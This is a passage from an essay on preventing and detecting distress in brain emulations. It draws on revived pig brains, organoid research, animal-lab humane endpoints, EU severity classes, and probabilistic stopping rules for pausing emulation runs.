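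A safer method is to test one neuron at a time. For each neuron i, the developers would give the model the recorded activity of all the neurons that connect to it, and calculate what it should do next:

predicted rᵢ(t + Δ) = F(recorded activity of i's inputs up to time t)

Here rᵢ is the neuron's firing rate, Δ is a short interval, and F is the emulation's rule for that neuron. The developers would compare the prediction with the recording, then start the next interval from the recording. Nothing resembling a mouse's whole brain would ever run, so this is probably the least risky way to test how a pain circuit responds to harm.

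Testing a model's predictions for a single neuron requires recordings of that neuron and nearly all its inputs, which do not yet exist for pain circuits in mammals. Good predictions for single neurons also do not guarantee an accurate emulation of the whole brain, because errors can build up when the neurons run together.

Recordings also depend on the situation in which researchers made them. Minnick and colleagues recorded a simulated fly's leg commands, then replayed them with the fly's starting direction turned by 30 degrees. The fly reached 2 per cent of the smell sources, compared with 94 per cent when it could respond to what it sensed. An emulated mouse that received another mouse's recorded sensations would have a similar problem, because the sensations would stop matching its movements as soon as it moved differently from the recorded mouse.

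Developers could also test groups of neurons separately, such as the spinal cord or the path from the skin to the brain. An isolated piece of spinal cord is much less likely to feel pain than a whole emulation. Minnick and colleagues ran a similar test on 15 pathways, outside the fly's body but with the rest of the network still connected. Seven met every criterion the team had set in advance, and several of the failures revealed parts missing from the model, such as gap junctions.

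The runaway loop shows that testing parts separately can miss how they interact. Silencing three types of neuron one at a time suggested that silencing all three together would leave 46 per cent of the Kenyon cells active, but it left 25 per cent. The parts of a pain circuit could likewise pass their own tests but behave abnormally when connected. Testing larger combinations would catch more of these faults, but each addition makes it more likely that the circuit can feel. Developers should start with the smallest combinations and repair any faults before adding more parts.

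### What thermometers can teach

Early thermometer makers faced a similar circular problem, which the philosopher Hasok Chang has studied. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that they had to know how a substance expanded with temperature to judge whether it was right for a thermometer, but they needed a reliable thermometer to find that out. Even when thermometers were all marked at the freezing and boiling points of water, their readings differed between those points. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on Chang's book, reports that when a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

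In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, and rejected types that failed. Developers could use a similar test by having two teams build emulations from the same brain scan with different software. If the same harmless stimulus produced different activity in the two emulations' pain pathways, at least one emulation would be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy, because both teams might have left out the same neuromodulators.

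In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, the philosopher Matthias Michel uses an even earlier stage of this history to argue that researchers can test measures of consciousness without having a perfect one. People first checked instruments for detecting heat against their own sense of hot and cold, which they knew was unreliable. If someone puts one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The water cannot be both, so touch must be wrong. An instrument that agreed with touch in ordinary cases and avoided this contradiction was therefore better than touch.

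Michel applies the same reasoning to two imperfect ways of telling whether someone consciously saw a picture. Researchers can measure how well the person distinguishes it from others, or ask whether they saw it. People with blindsight can distinguish things they say they cannot see, while cautious people may deny seeing something faint. If the two methods agree in clear cases, both become more credible. Where they disagree, researchers can look for a reason to trust one over the other.

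He also describes a way to correct a single method. Physicists calculate how magnetic fields and collisions between atoms would affect an atomic clock, then adjust for them. Emulation developers could similarly introduce a known fault into a small isolated circuit and measure how it changed the indicator. If the full model later showed the same pattern, they would know to check for that fault.

But pain has no equivalent of boiling water. A completely silent emulation could serve as a low fixed point, since hardly anyone would think it was in distress. A high fixed point would require an emulation in severe pain, which developers are trying to avoid. Michel does not claim that anyone has fully calibrated a measure of consciousness. Mckilliam argues in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that this kind of gradual refinement faces serious challenges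 because our access to consciousness is so limited. Agreement between indicators might show only that they detect the same nociception. Michel warns in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* that researchers may not know whether a procedure measures what they intend it to.

Even so, combining indicators helps if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a second indicator is as good as the first in the worked example, but depends on separate circuits with their own 30 per cent chance of being faithful. Alarms from both would raise the probability of distress to about 46 per cent, and an alarm from a third such indicator would raise it to 62 per cent. If the same fault could set off the first two together, the probability after both alarms would be 32 per cent, the same as after one alarm.

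In an emulated mouse, firing in the pain pathway and a preference for a chamber associated with relief would be a reasonable pair of signs of distress to monitor. A disconnected leg could keep the mouse from reaching the chamber but would leave the firing intact. Licking and guarding a wound would be a worse pair, because a single movement fault could affect both. A missing neuromodulator might distort all four signs, so developers should check for shared causes before counting several signs as separate evidence.

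### Does emulation make suffering measurable?

*The Mousing Problem* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that Eon's fly has moved digital suffering from philosophy to "empirical measurement". It also uses three experiments with genetically altered mice to argue that an animal's capacity to suffer depends on how it became intelligent, not on intelligence itself.

Emulation would make more things measurable, because developers can read every simulated neuron. The sphinx's developers could do that too, but they called their model's activity uninterpretable. More complete recordings of a faulty emulation would not make its indicators more reliable.

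The mouse experiments do not fill this gap either, because they involved living animals and at most provide predictions about what a faithful emulation should do. Two of them also changed molecules that an ordinary connectome does not show. The "Doogie" mice had extra copies of part of a receptor involved in learning, and the PDE4B mice had a less active enzyme inside their cells. An emulation built from wiring alone might miss the differences the argument depends on.

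The paper is right that some questions about digital suffering can be studied by experiment. Developers could test whether an emulated mouse has a working pain pathway, whether a painkiller reduces activity in that pathway, and whether the mouse seeks relief. Each result would be only as reliable as the emulated circuits involved, and using the results to measure suffering would still require assuming that the emulation can feel.

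## Revived pig brains and brain organoids

Some biologists already work with brain tissue that might begin to feel something without being able to show it. In 2019 a team at Yale University restored some functions in the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours, while keeping the brains electrically silent. Hundreds of laboratories now grow brain organoids, small clusters of human neurons made from stem cells, and researchers are still discussing which signs of feeling they should watch for.

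### Pig brains four hours after slaughter

For *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (2019), Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues collected the heads of pigs killed for food. Four hours after death, they connected each brain's main arteries to BrainEx, a system that pumped an artificial oxygen-carrying fluid through the brain in pulses like a heartbeat. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* compares the system to an artificial lung combined with a dialysis machine. The team warmed each brain from 25 to 37°C over two hours and kept the fluid flowing for six hours in all. They used about 300 brains, mostly to develop the method, and reported results from 32.

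Several functions returned. Blood vessels widened in response to a drug, immune cells reacted to a bacterial toxin, and the brains consumed oxygen and glucose. Brains that received a simpler fluid swelled and broke down. After the six hours, the team cut slices from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Neurons in the slices fired when stimulated and received spontaneous signals from other neurons, though *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* notes that this evidence comes from a small number of cells.

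To check for awareness, the researchers looked for organised electrical activity across the brain. They used 20 electrodes, placed on the brain's upper surface in a grid of about 4 by 3 centimetres, and a commercial monitor designed for patients. The recordings stayed flat throughout.

### Why the team kept the brains silent

The fluid contained drugs that reduce the firing of neurons. Axios' *Scientists revive some brain cells in pigs* (2019) identifies one as lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug. According to Science News Explores' *In a first, scientists keep cells alive*, the researchers suspected that too much firing would damage the brains. The drugs were therefore meant to protect cells, but they also made awareness less likely.

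The team kept a general anaesthetic ready in case organised activity appeared anyway. They planned to give it and cool the brain until the recording was flat again. Stephen Latham, a bioethicist on the team, told Science News Explores that they would have stopped the experiment immediately. He was worried about creating an experience in an organ cut off from any living being.

Detecting distress would have been much harder than preventing it. A brain without a body cannot grimace, guard a wound or choose between chambers, so most of the tests that work on a live pig were unavailable. The team avoided the problem by treating any organised activity as a reason to act, whether or not it was related to pain. Even the slow waves of deep sleep would presumably have triggered the plan. The team could accept such false alarms because it was studying cells and circulation, which did not require an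 aware brain.

The surgery also cut the nerves that could have carried pain signals to the brain. This would not have prevented pain that began in the brain itself, as phantom limb pain can, so the plan to silence the brain was still needed.

The precautions were largely voluntary. Yale's animal care committee did not have to oversee the work because the pigs were already dead. Neuroscience News reports that everyone involved agreed in advance not to run experiments involving revived brain-wide activity without clear ethical standards and institutional oversight.

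Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, say it is not implausible that the revived brains had some kind of conscious experience despite the precautions. The flat recordings are good evidence against organised activity in the cortex, but surface electrodes can miss deeper activity. The recordings are therefore less reassuring if Panksepp is right that feelings arise mainly below the cortex.

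### What silence cost the science

The whole brains were electrically silent, but neurons in the slices could fire. Preparing the slices had washed out the drugs, so Vrselja and colleagues could not tell whether the drugs had kept the whole brains silent or whether four hours without oxygen had destroyed their ability to produce organised activity. Six hours may also have been too short for activity to return, since in earlier experiments on other animals, the longer a brain had gone without blood, the longer its electrical activity took to return.

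The experiment therefore did not show whether a brain can regain organised activity four hours after death. Testing this would require leaving out the drugs and risking the return of awareness. Vrselja and colleagues think any experiment meant to maintain such activity should require more extensive ethical review.

Another team has since treated electrical activity as a measure of success. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* (2024) describes experiments on the brains of 27 pigs, using a fluid based on whole blood and, in some cases, a liver connected to the same circuit. The researchers wanted to know how well the brain recovers after the heart stops, which they could not have learned if they had suppressed its electrical activity.

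### Donated human brains

Vrselja now runs Bexorg, a company founded in 2021 that tests drugs on donated human brains. Felix (2026), a student newspaper, reports that the company maintains each brain for 24 hours and then slices it for analysis. FIAMC's *Dignitas Cerebri*, a critical commentary from a federation of Catholic doctors, says technicians give the brains the anaesthetic propofol to prevent electrical activity. According to Bleeding Edge Biology's *Brain Perfusion Drug Testing*, the company has processed over 700 brains and plans to process up to 1,600 a year.

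Silencing the brains limits what the company can learn about a drug. Ryan Whalen points out in The Debrief that researchers would not notice if a drug could cause seizures, because a silenced brain cannot have them.

Whalen also reports that Bexorg hopes to extend its runs from 24 hours to two weeks. This would give a brain much longer to recover, so the company would depend more on the anaesthetic and on monitoring to confirm that it was working. Futurism's *Dead or Alive?* notes that Bexorg has not published any papers on its human brains, so outsiders cannot easily judge the anaesthetic or the monitoring.

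### Signs of sentience in organoids

Brain organoids grow from stem cells, which organise themselves into tissue resembling part of a developing brain. The largest contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. Most are no more than a few millimetres wide because they lack blood vessels, and oxygen cannot reach the middle of anything much larger. Researchers can join several organoids into an "assembloid", in which signals pass from one part to the next.

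In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at the Asilomar Conference in California to discuss how to oversee this work. The conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, published in September 2026, considers it unlikely that current organoids are conscious. They lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers consider essential for consciousness in mammals. Unless transplanted, they also have no senses, no way to act and no body to regulate.

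According to the report, some organoids have more neurons than a honeybee, which may well be sentient. This is a weak reason for concern by itself, because a bee's neurons form a working brain connected to eyes, wings and a gut, but it does show that small size alone cannot rule out sentience.

Participants proposed comparing organoids with simple animals that seem sentient. They also suggested watching for sustained rhythmic activity, responses to stimuli, and signs that an organoid represents its own internal state. None of these signs is specific to pain. The brain produces sustained rhythms during dreamless sleep, and a reflex is a response to a stimulus. The signs might help researchers decide which organoids to examine more closely, but they would not show whether an organoid felt good or bad.

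The conference also discussed thresholds of size, complexity or function that would trigger a mandatory ethical review, but did not set any. The main international guidelines for stem cell research require scientists only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the organoids are. The guidelines have had three substantial revisions in 18 years. Nobody keeps a central record of the research, so an organoid could cross a threshold without any outside body knowing.

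The field is already outpacing the report. Published studies have kept organoids alive for nearly two years at most, according to the report, but Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, describes organoids that an international team kept alive for five. The report recommends spending two to three years on developing guidelines and a system for monitoring the field. Most working groups preferred guidance to binding rules, partly because they feared that scientists would ignore rules that were too bureaucratic.

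### Assuming that organoids are conscious

Niikawa and colleagues argue that people should assume something is conscious if theories disagree about whether it is, and if treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good. Under this precautionary principle, researchers should not wait for a test of consciousness.

Organoids meet both conditions. Under integrated information theory, even current organoids may be conscious. Theories on which consciousness requires a body interacting with its surroundings imply that an organoid in a dish cannot be conscious. If organoids are conscious, ignoring this could harm them, but treating an unconscious organoid as conscious does it no harm.

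Researchers who assume that an organoid is conscious can then ask what it might experience. Niikawa and colleagues compare this to smelling vanilla from a closed box. If you already know that the box contains ice cream, the smell is good evidence that the flavor is vanilla, but otherwise the smell could come from a cake or perfume. Similarly, a conscious organoid that resembles the visual cortex might experience flashes of light, and one that resembles the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, might have primitive emotions.

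Critics could reply that this only replaces one unanswerable question with another. Niikawa and colleagues respond that the second question is easier, because scientists have already linked many human experiences to particular brain areas and stimuli. This is partly convincing. A resemblance to the limbic system might suggest that tissue can have emotions, but not whether they are pleasant. The comparison with human brains is also less reliable if the tissue has developed abnormally, just as an indicator is less reliable in a faulty emulation.

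A second objection is that the principle could protect almost anything, since panpsychists think that even microscopic particles are conscious. Niikawa and colleagues reply that people need to apply it only where there is already an ethical concern, and that moral status depends on whether something can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, not on consciousness alone.

The principle could also delay treatments for patients, so Niikawa and colleagues would let people set it aside if following it would greatly harm human well-being and most theories of consciousness imply that the organoid is not conscious. Counting theories is crude, because a popular idea may have several versions and an equally plausible idea may have only one. Estimating the probability that an organoid can feel would be better, but nobody has a reliable way to do that.

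They propose rules adapted from animal research for organoids that might have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Scientists should use as few organoids as possible, choose the least sophisticated kind that will answer their question, and give the organoids no more capacity for suffering than the work requires.

The principle would go further than Sandberg's rule if developers applied it to an emulation, because they would treat it as certain that the emulation can feel. Neither the principle nor the rule would make an indicator of distress more reliable.

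### Human tissue in a mouse's brain

An animal that receives a brain organoid can show distress through its behaviour, unlike an organoid in a dish. In September 2026, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *Nature* that they had transplanted human tissue into mice engineered to lack almost all of their cerebral cortex. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), the human cells filled the space and formed working connections with the mouse's brain and spinal cord.

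The usual signs of pain may mean something different in a mouse that has hardly any cortex of its own and a transplant of human tissue. Damage to the insula, part of the cortex, can make a mouse grimace less, so a calm face would be weak evidence that this mouse was comfortable. Comparing it with a similar mouse that had not received a transplant would show what the human tissue had changed. But if the mouse with the transplant grimaced more, it might be in more pain or better able to show it.

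Participants at the Asilomar Conference pointed out that animal care committees judge a procedure by what a normal member of the species can feel, but a transplant might change what the animal can feel. Some wanted additional reviews to consider this possibility and decide which signs of distress should end an experiment.

### How an emulation differs

These cases offer only partial models for a brain emulation, as the table shows.

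| Question | Revived pig brain | Organoid in a dish | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers block activity without ruining the experiment? | Yes, when studying cells or circulation | Sometimes, but not when studying how circuits work | Not during a full run |
| Can they record everything? | No, mainly activity near the surface | No, only a sample of the neurons | Yes, everything the model includes |
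| Is there a healthy original to compare it with? | Other living pigs | No, though it partly resembles a developing brain | Yes, if they recorded the animal before the scan |
| Can they pause it and restore an earlier state? | Cooling slows it, but they cannot restore an earlier state | No | Yes |

An emulation team could not follow the Yale team's plan for long, because an emulation team is trying to produce organised activity. It would learn almost nothing about an emulation's fidelity if the emulation stayed permanently silent. The team could delay the risk by testing small parts first. It could also silence the whole model by stopping the program, without relying on a simulated anaesthetic that might paralyse the emulation but leave it aware.

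Researchers can compare an emulation with the original brain. This is a major advantage over working with organoids, for which there are no earlier recordings of the same tissue in a healthy brain. But the comparison would be less helpful if a fault put the emulation into a state that no healthy animal had ever been in.

False alarms would also be much less disruptive for an emulation team. If the Yale team had cooled and anaesthetised a brain, it would have changed many of the things it was trying to measure, and could not have restored the brain to its earlier condition. An emulation team could pause the emulation and resume it. Pausing would not undo any distress that had already happened, so monitoring would have to begin with the first simulated activity. The Yale team similarly began recording before it turned on the pump.

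## Humane endpoints, and a stopping rule for an emulation

Before switching on its pump, the Yale team had decided what to do if a pig brain became active. Similarly, laboratories that use living animals choose a humane endpoint before each experiment. This is the earliest sign at which staff must treat an animal, withdraw it from the experiment or kill it to limit its suffering. The equivalent for an emulation is a stopping rule, which sets in advance the conditions for pausing or ending a run.

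### How animal laboratories decide when to stop

In 1985 Morton and Griffiths proposed that laboratories score each sign of pain or illness by severity and act on the total. They presented the scheme as a prototype that still needed testing, according to Penny Hawkins's *Recognising and assessing pain, suffering and distress in laboratory animals* (2002). Hawkins, who worked for the animal charity RSPCA, visited 28 British research establishments and found that all of them kept written observations of their animals but only 9 used score sheets. Observers often disagree about which score to give, so the US National Academies suggest in their guidance that it may be simpler to record whether a sign is present.

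The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Recognition, Assessment, and Use of Clinical Signs* (2000), written for safety tests of chemicals, recommends checking every animal at least once a day, examining it closely at least once a week, and checking more often after the first abnormal sign. In a long study, staff can sometimes interrupt a suffering animal's exposure to the chemical or lower the dose instead of killing it. The document also recommends ending a study early if its question has been answered or clearly never will be.

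Stopping too soon also has drawbacks. The National Research Council's *Recognition and Alleviation of Pain in Laboratory Animals* (2009) points out that if a study ends before it meets its objectives, the animals have arguably been wasted. A regulator may require the study to be repeated with new animals.

Damage to an animal's brain can make a good endpoint misleading. The people Hawkins interviewed named body weight as a useful, objective measure more often than any other sign. But some told her that an induced stroke can damage the brain's feeding centres, so that an animal eats too little without necessarily feeling worse. Almost any sign could be misleading in a similar way in a faulty emulation.

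### A score sheet worked through

The *Animal Welfare Monitoring Sheet*, a form on the University of Pretoria's website, has five headings, and the observer gives each a score from 0 to 3. The table applies the form to an imaginary mouse on two separate days after surgery, and to an emulated mouse whose motor neurons have no working connection to its muscles.

| Heading | Live mouse, Tuesday | Live mouse, Wednesday | Emulated mouse |
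|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 3 (hunched, fur on end) | 3 | 0 |
| Food and water | 2 (has lost 12% of its weight) | 3 (takes nothing) | 3 (takes nothing) |
| Natural behaviour | 1 (minor changes) | 1 | 3 (very still) |
| Response when handled | 1 (slightly subdued) | 1 | 3 (very weak) |
| Clinical signs | 1 (slightly dehydrated) | 1 | 0 |
| Extra points | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 12 |

On Tuesday the live mouse's total is between 5 and 9, so staff should monitor it carefully and consider a painkiller. On Wednesday it stops eating and drinking, which raises its food and water score by one point to 3. This is its second score of 3, and an animal with more than one 3 gets an extra point for each, so the mouse gets two more points. Its total rises to 11, above the action threshold of 10. Staff should now treat the mouse as suffering, relieve its pain, seek a second opinion and consider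 ending its part in the experiment. A total of 15 or more means severe pain and calls the whole experimental plan into question.

The emulated mouse scores 12 even if it is comfortable, because one fault raises its score under three headings. If its body were instead replaying a healthy mouse's movements, it could score 0 while in agony.

Even for live animals, a score sheet needs adjusting to each experiment. This one gives 1 point for a weight loss of less than 5 per cent and 2 points for a loss of 10 to 15 per cent, so it has no score for a mouse that has lost 7 per cent. An expert group of the European Commission (2012) strongly advises laboratories not to use its example sheets unchanged, even for the same procedure.

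### Severity classes, and whether the law covers software

Under the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), every procedure on an animal belongs to one of four classes:

- **Non-recovery:** the whole procedure takes place under a general anaesthetic, and the animal never wakes up.
- **Mild:** the animal is likely to experience mild pain or distress for a short time.
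- **Moderate:** the pain or distress is moderate but short, or mild but long-lasting.
- **Severe:** the pain or distress is severe, or moderate and long-lasting.

The directive classes a brief, mildly painful stimulus that the animal can avoid as mild, and inescapable shocks that produce learned helplessness as severe. With rare exceptions, it bans procedures likely to cause severe, long-lasting suffering that nobody can relieve.

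None of this applies to software, because the European Union directive covers only live vertebrates other than humans and live cephalopods, such as octopuses. Even real fruit flies are excluded. The directive also requires researchers to use a satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible, and an accurate emulation of a mouse might count as one. The law could therefore encourage a laboratory to run procedures on an emulation that it would forbid on a live mouse.

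Emulation teams could adopt the severity classes voluntarily. A yoked experiment with inescapable shocks would then count as severe for an emulated rat too, and so would leaving an emulated dog completely alone for a long time.

### The probability at which to stop

A score of 10 on a monitoring sheet is a judgement about when an animal's suffering outweighs the value of continuing. For an emulation, developers can make this judgement explicit. Let p be the probability that the emulation is in distress, h the cost of continuing if it is, and c the cost of stopping if it isn't. Continuing has an expected cost of p × h and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, so the team should stop when

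p h > (1 − p) c, or equivalently p > c / (c + h)

The threshold is 10 per cent if h is nine times c, and 1 per cent if h is 99 times c.

The formula can also show that a run should not start. For the example model with a 30 per cent chance of being faithful, the probability of distress was 14 per cent even when the indicator gave no alarm. An alarm would raise it, so no result could bring it below 10 per cent, and the team should not start. If the model first passed a harmless test of fidelity, the probability after no alarm would be 9 per cent, just low enough to continue.

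These figures assume that the emulation can feel. A team that gives this a one in five chance should reduce the 14 per cent to about 3 per cent, and could go ahead. Only a team more than about 70 per cent sure that the emulation can feel would have to cancel the run.

### Setting the two costs

The value of h should increase with the intensity of the distress, how long it could last before the next check, and the number of copies running. Suppose a team starts 1,000 copies with the same faults. If c is no higher for stopping all of them than for stopping one, the threshold falls from 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. But if each copy is answering a different research question, c grows in proportion to h and the threshold stays at 10 per cent.

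The harm c done by stopping depends on whether the team pauses the run or abandons it. A pause wastes a little computing time, whereas abandoning the run could lose months of work. If an hour of distress counts as 99 units of harm, a pause as 1 and abandoning the run as 99, the team should pause when the probability of distress reaches 1 per cent but abandon the run only when it reaches 50 per cent. Between those two thresholds, it should keep the emulation paused and investigate.

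One way to compare such different harms is the reincarnation test that Savulescu proposes for animal research in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*. People choose the rules without knowing whether they will come back as a human who might benefit from the research or as one of the laboratory animals. If the research uses an emulation, they might come back as a patient who needs a treatment or as one of a thousand copies of it.

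Many people would object to the result. Those who think animal suffering matters less than human suffering would want a lower h, and patients waiting for a treatment would want a higher c. Some defenders of animals would reject any calculation in which large enough benefits could justify severe suffering. People who are certain that no program can feel would set p at zero, which makes h irrelevant.

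The formula is also neutral about risk. People who most want to avoid the worst outcome would stop earlier than it recommends, while those who most want to avoid giving up research for nothing would stop later. In a 2026 commentary on Jonathan Birch's work, the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between such kinds of risk aversion, because they lead to different policies.

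### Birch's proportionate precautions

Birch, who led the British review of sentience in octopuses and crabs, rejects fixed thresholds in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He argues that requiring a risk to fall to, say, 10 per cent would be arbitrary and would ignore the details of each case. He adds that people have no agreed probabilities to put into such a rule. The formula's threshold changes with the costs, which partly answers the first objection but not the second. Birch would let experts present a calculation of this kind as long as it didn't settle the decision.

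His own method starts by asking whether something is a "sentience candidate". This means that the evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience, and that enough is known to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Experts would decide this. A panel of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens would then judge whether a proposed precaution was proportionate, using four tests:

1. Is it permissible in principle? Pausing an emulated mouse surely is, but deleting an emulated person might violate a basic right.
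2. Is it adequate? It should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible option can. A pause that depends on a useless indicator would fail.
3. Is it reasonably necessary? A ban on every neural simulation would impose needless costs if only whole-brain runs were risky.
4. Is it consistent with how people treat similar risks? Stricter rules for emulated mice than for live ones would need a justification, especially if they drove laboratories back to live mice.

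Birch gives citizens this role because he thinks ethicists have no special authority to decide which risks a society should accept. A laboratory could not assemble 150 people for every run, but Birch suggests that smaller organisations could apply the same tests through panels that include a few members of the public. Such a panel could approve the values of h and c before a series of runs.

Birch counts an emulated insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it behaves in the ways that make the real animal a candidate. This test is less helpful during development, when an emulation might feel something but be unable to behave like a mouse. Birch's rule for organoids may suit this stage better. Under that rule, an organoid is a candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Applied to emulations, the rule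 could cover a partial model that has never moved a limb.

### Simulated time

The daily check recommended by the OECD would be far too infrequent for a fast emulation. If a program runs 1,000 times faster than a real brain, a day in the laboratory is 1,000 days for the emulation, longer than most laboratory mice live. Even if a person responds to an alarm within a minute, the emulation could experience almost 17 more hours of distress. More generally,

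extra distress per copy = k × (time until the next check + time taken to respond)

Here k is the emulation's speed relative to a living brain. If the program checks every 10 seconds and a person takes a minute to respond, an emulation running at k = 1,000 could be in distress for up to 19 hours of its own time. If the program checks and pauses the emulation automatically within a hundredth of a second, the maximum falls to 10 seconds.

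The severity classes depend on duration, so a fast emulation could go from moderate to severe suffering within a few minutes of real time. Developers should therefore set every limit in simulated time and let the software pause the run without waiting for a person. They could also run new versions slowly until they have tested the alarm.

Current fly models may run slower than real time, so a delay adds less simulated experience. At a tenth of normal speed, a minute's delay adds only six simulated seconds. But a person watching might not recognise a struggle in slow motion, so software should measure movements in simulated seconds too.

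### Pausing, ending, rolling back and blocking pain

A team that detects possible distress has four main options.

| Response | Effect on the distress | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | Stops it while the program is off | It returns when the run resumes |
| End the run and delete the emulation | Stops it permanently | Destroys evidence, and might amount to killing |
| Roll back to an earlier saved state | Returns the emulation to a time before it began | The same fault causes it again |
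| Block pain and continue | May relieve it | May remove only the signs |

Pausing should come first because the team can still choose any of the others afterwards.

Before rolling back, the team should find out when the distress began, which may be well before the alarm. If the pain pathway became overactive a minute before the alarm and the team restores a state from ten seconds before it, the emulation will already be in pain when it resumes.

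Blocking pain is the riskiest choice because the emulation keeps running. Drugs that paralyse live animals pose a similar problem because they can hide pain without relieving it. The European Union's directive on animal research forbids giving an animal a drug that stops it showing pain unless it also gets adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. Developers should likewise relieve an emulation's pain before disconnecting its face or limbs. If they cannot confirm that a simulated painkiller works at the source of the pain, they should keep the emulation paused.

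Savulescu thinks it is generally wrong to alter an existing animal so that it feels no pain, partly because the animal would probably injure itself. A simulated body can be made safe from injury, so this reason is weaker for an emulation. The main difficulty is knowing whether the alteration has worked.

### Examining saved activity

The team can learn a lot from a paused emulation without running it again, but only if they recorded its activity during the run. A saved state shows the voltages and connection strengths at one moment. Without a recording, the team would have to restore an earlier state and repeat the run, perhaps including the distress, to find out how the emulation reached that state.

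Recording every spike is practical. If a mouse's 70 million neurons each fire once a second on average, and each spike takes 8 bytes to store, the recording grows by 560 megabytes per simulated second, or about 2 terabytes per simulated hour. The team could also keep only the last ten simulated minutes, about 340 gigabytes, and save them permanently if an alarm went off.

With the recording, developers can trace an alarm backwards. Suppose a neuron in the pain pathway began firing too often. They can add up the input it received from each of its neighbours:

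input from j to i = wⱼᵢ × (number of spikes from j in the previous few milliseconds)

Developers can next examine the neighbours that contributed most. If the activity traces back to simulated skin, the emulation may have been responding to an injury. If it traces back to the neurons where the search began, the cause is probably a loop of neurons exciting one another. Developers can also compare the recording with those of live mice in similar situations.

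None of this requires the emulation to do anything, so it is very unlikely to cause new distress. Testing a repair carries more risk, because the team eventually has to run the changed model.

### False alarms from repeated checks

Frequent checks shorten any distress but produce more false alarms. If an undistressed emulation has a 5 per cent chance of triggering the alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

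1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent after 20 checks and 95 per cent after 60. A team that checked once per simulated minute would expect three false alarms per simulated hour.

The team could make each check stricter, but then it would miss more distress. A better method is to combine the evidence from successive checks, as factories do when they monitor a machine for faults. A running score S begins at zero and changes after each check:

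new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + ln LR)

LR is the likelihood ratio of the latest result. For an indicator with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, a positive result adds 2.8 to the score and a negative one subtracts 1.6. If the run pauses when S passes 5, two positive results in a row are enough to pause it, while two negative results cancel an isolated positive one. The chance of a false stop in 60 checks falls from 95 to about 14 per cent. An emulation in distress would still trigger a pause within two checks 64 per cent of the time, and within four checks 90 per cent.

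This works only if the errors are independent. A faulty loop could produce the same false result at every check, and the sixtieth result would add no evidence to the first. So once the score has triggered a pause, developers should look for the cause instead of treating a long series of alarms as proof. If pausing disrupts the work little enough, they could also investigate each positive result automatically and call a person only when the score passes 5.

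Too many alarms would also be dangerous, because engineers who have dismissed fifty may not look carefully at the next one. Hawkins lists human habituation among the problems in animal laboratories.

### Explaining alarms away as bugs

An emulation in development will nearly always contain a bug that could explain an alarm. The team has a strong incentive to accept that explanation, because it lets work continue and makes the distress seem unreal. But a bug can cause real distress as easily as it can cause a false alarm.

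Finding a bug should not be enough for developers to restart the emulation. They could write down the activity they would expect the bug to cause, then check this against the saved recording. They should also explain why that activity would not have been distressing. If they can't, they should record the episode as possible distress, even after fixing the bug.

A repair can also stop the alarm without helping the emulation. Birch warns that once people know which signs count as evidence of sentience, a system or its designers may learn to manipulate those signs, which then deserve less weight. A team that keeps adjusting a model until its alarm stops may be doing this unintentionally. Hiding one indicator from the engineers who make the repairs would provide a check.

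The stopping rule will need to change as the team learns more. *Humane endpoints*, from Britain's national centre for reducing animal use (NC3Rs), advises laboratories to review endpoints throughout an experiment, change them where necessary and report them with the results. For emulations, a team could tighten the rule at any time but loosen it only between runs and with outside approval. Without those limits, the team could raise the threshold just after an inconvenient alarm.

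### Who can stop a run

Under the OECD's guidance, the study director normally decides whether to kill an animal, after consulting a veterinarian and an experienced technician. Someone with authority to act must be reachable at all times, including nights and holidays. The European directive also requires the people responsible for a project to stop any unnecessary pain, and it requires a separate person on site to oversee the animals' welfare.

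An emulation team could divide the power to pause and restart runs differently, because a mistaken pause does little damage. The software and every member of staff should be able to pause a run without permission. Restarting after a serious alarm should require the agreement of someone whose career and salary do not depend on the project. That person would need access to the recordings and enough technical knowledge to question the team's explanation.

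Chomanski doubts that appointing a guardian solves the problem. An emulation depends on its creators for its survival, its surroundings and even the contents of its mind, and any official who protects it will have their own interests and blind spots. He considers monitoring, punishment and licences for creators, but worries that powerful groups would capture the licensing body. He also finds little evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects.

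For human emulations, he prefers competition among protectors. An emulated person who could earn money might pay a protection agency and switch to another if it did a poor job, or become a citizen of whichever country offered the best protection. This would make the emulation less dependent on any single guardian. But an unfinished emulation has no income and may not be able to speak, and one that its developers have paused cannot switch protectors.

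Animal emulations could not use these agencies either, so Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He recognises that these people would profit if emulations suffered, and thinks insurance companies might limit the problem. An insurer could refuse to cover a laboratory unless it kept complete recordings and let an outsider stop its runs.

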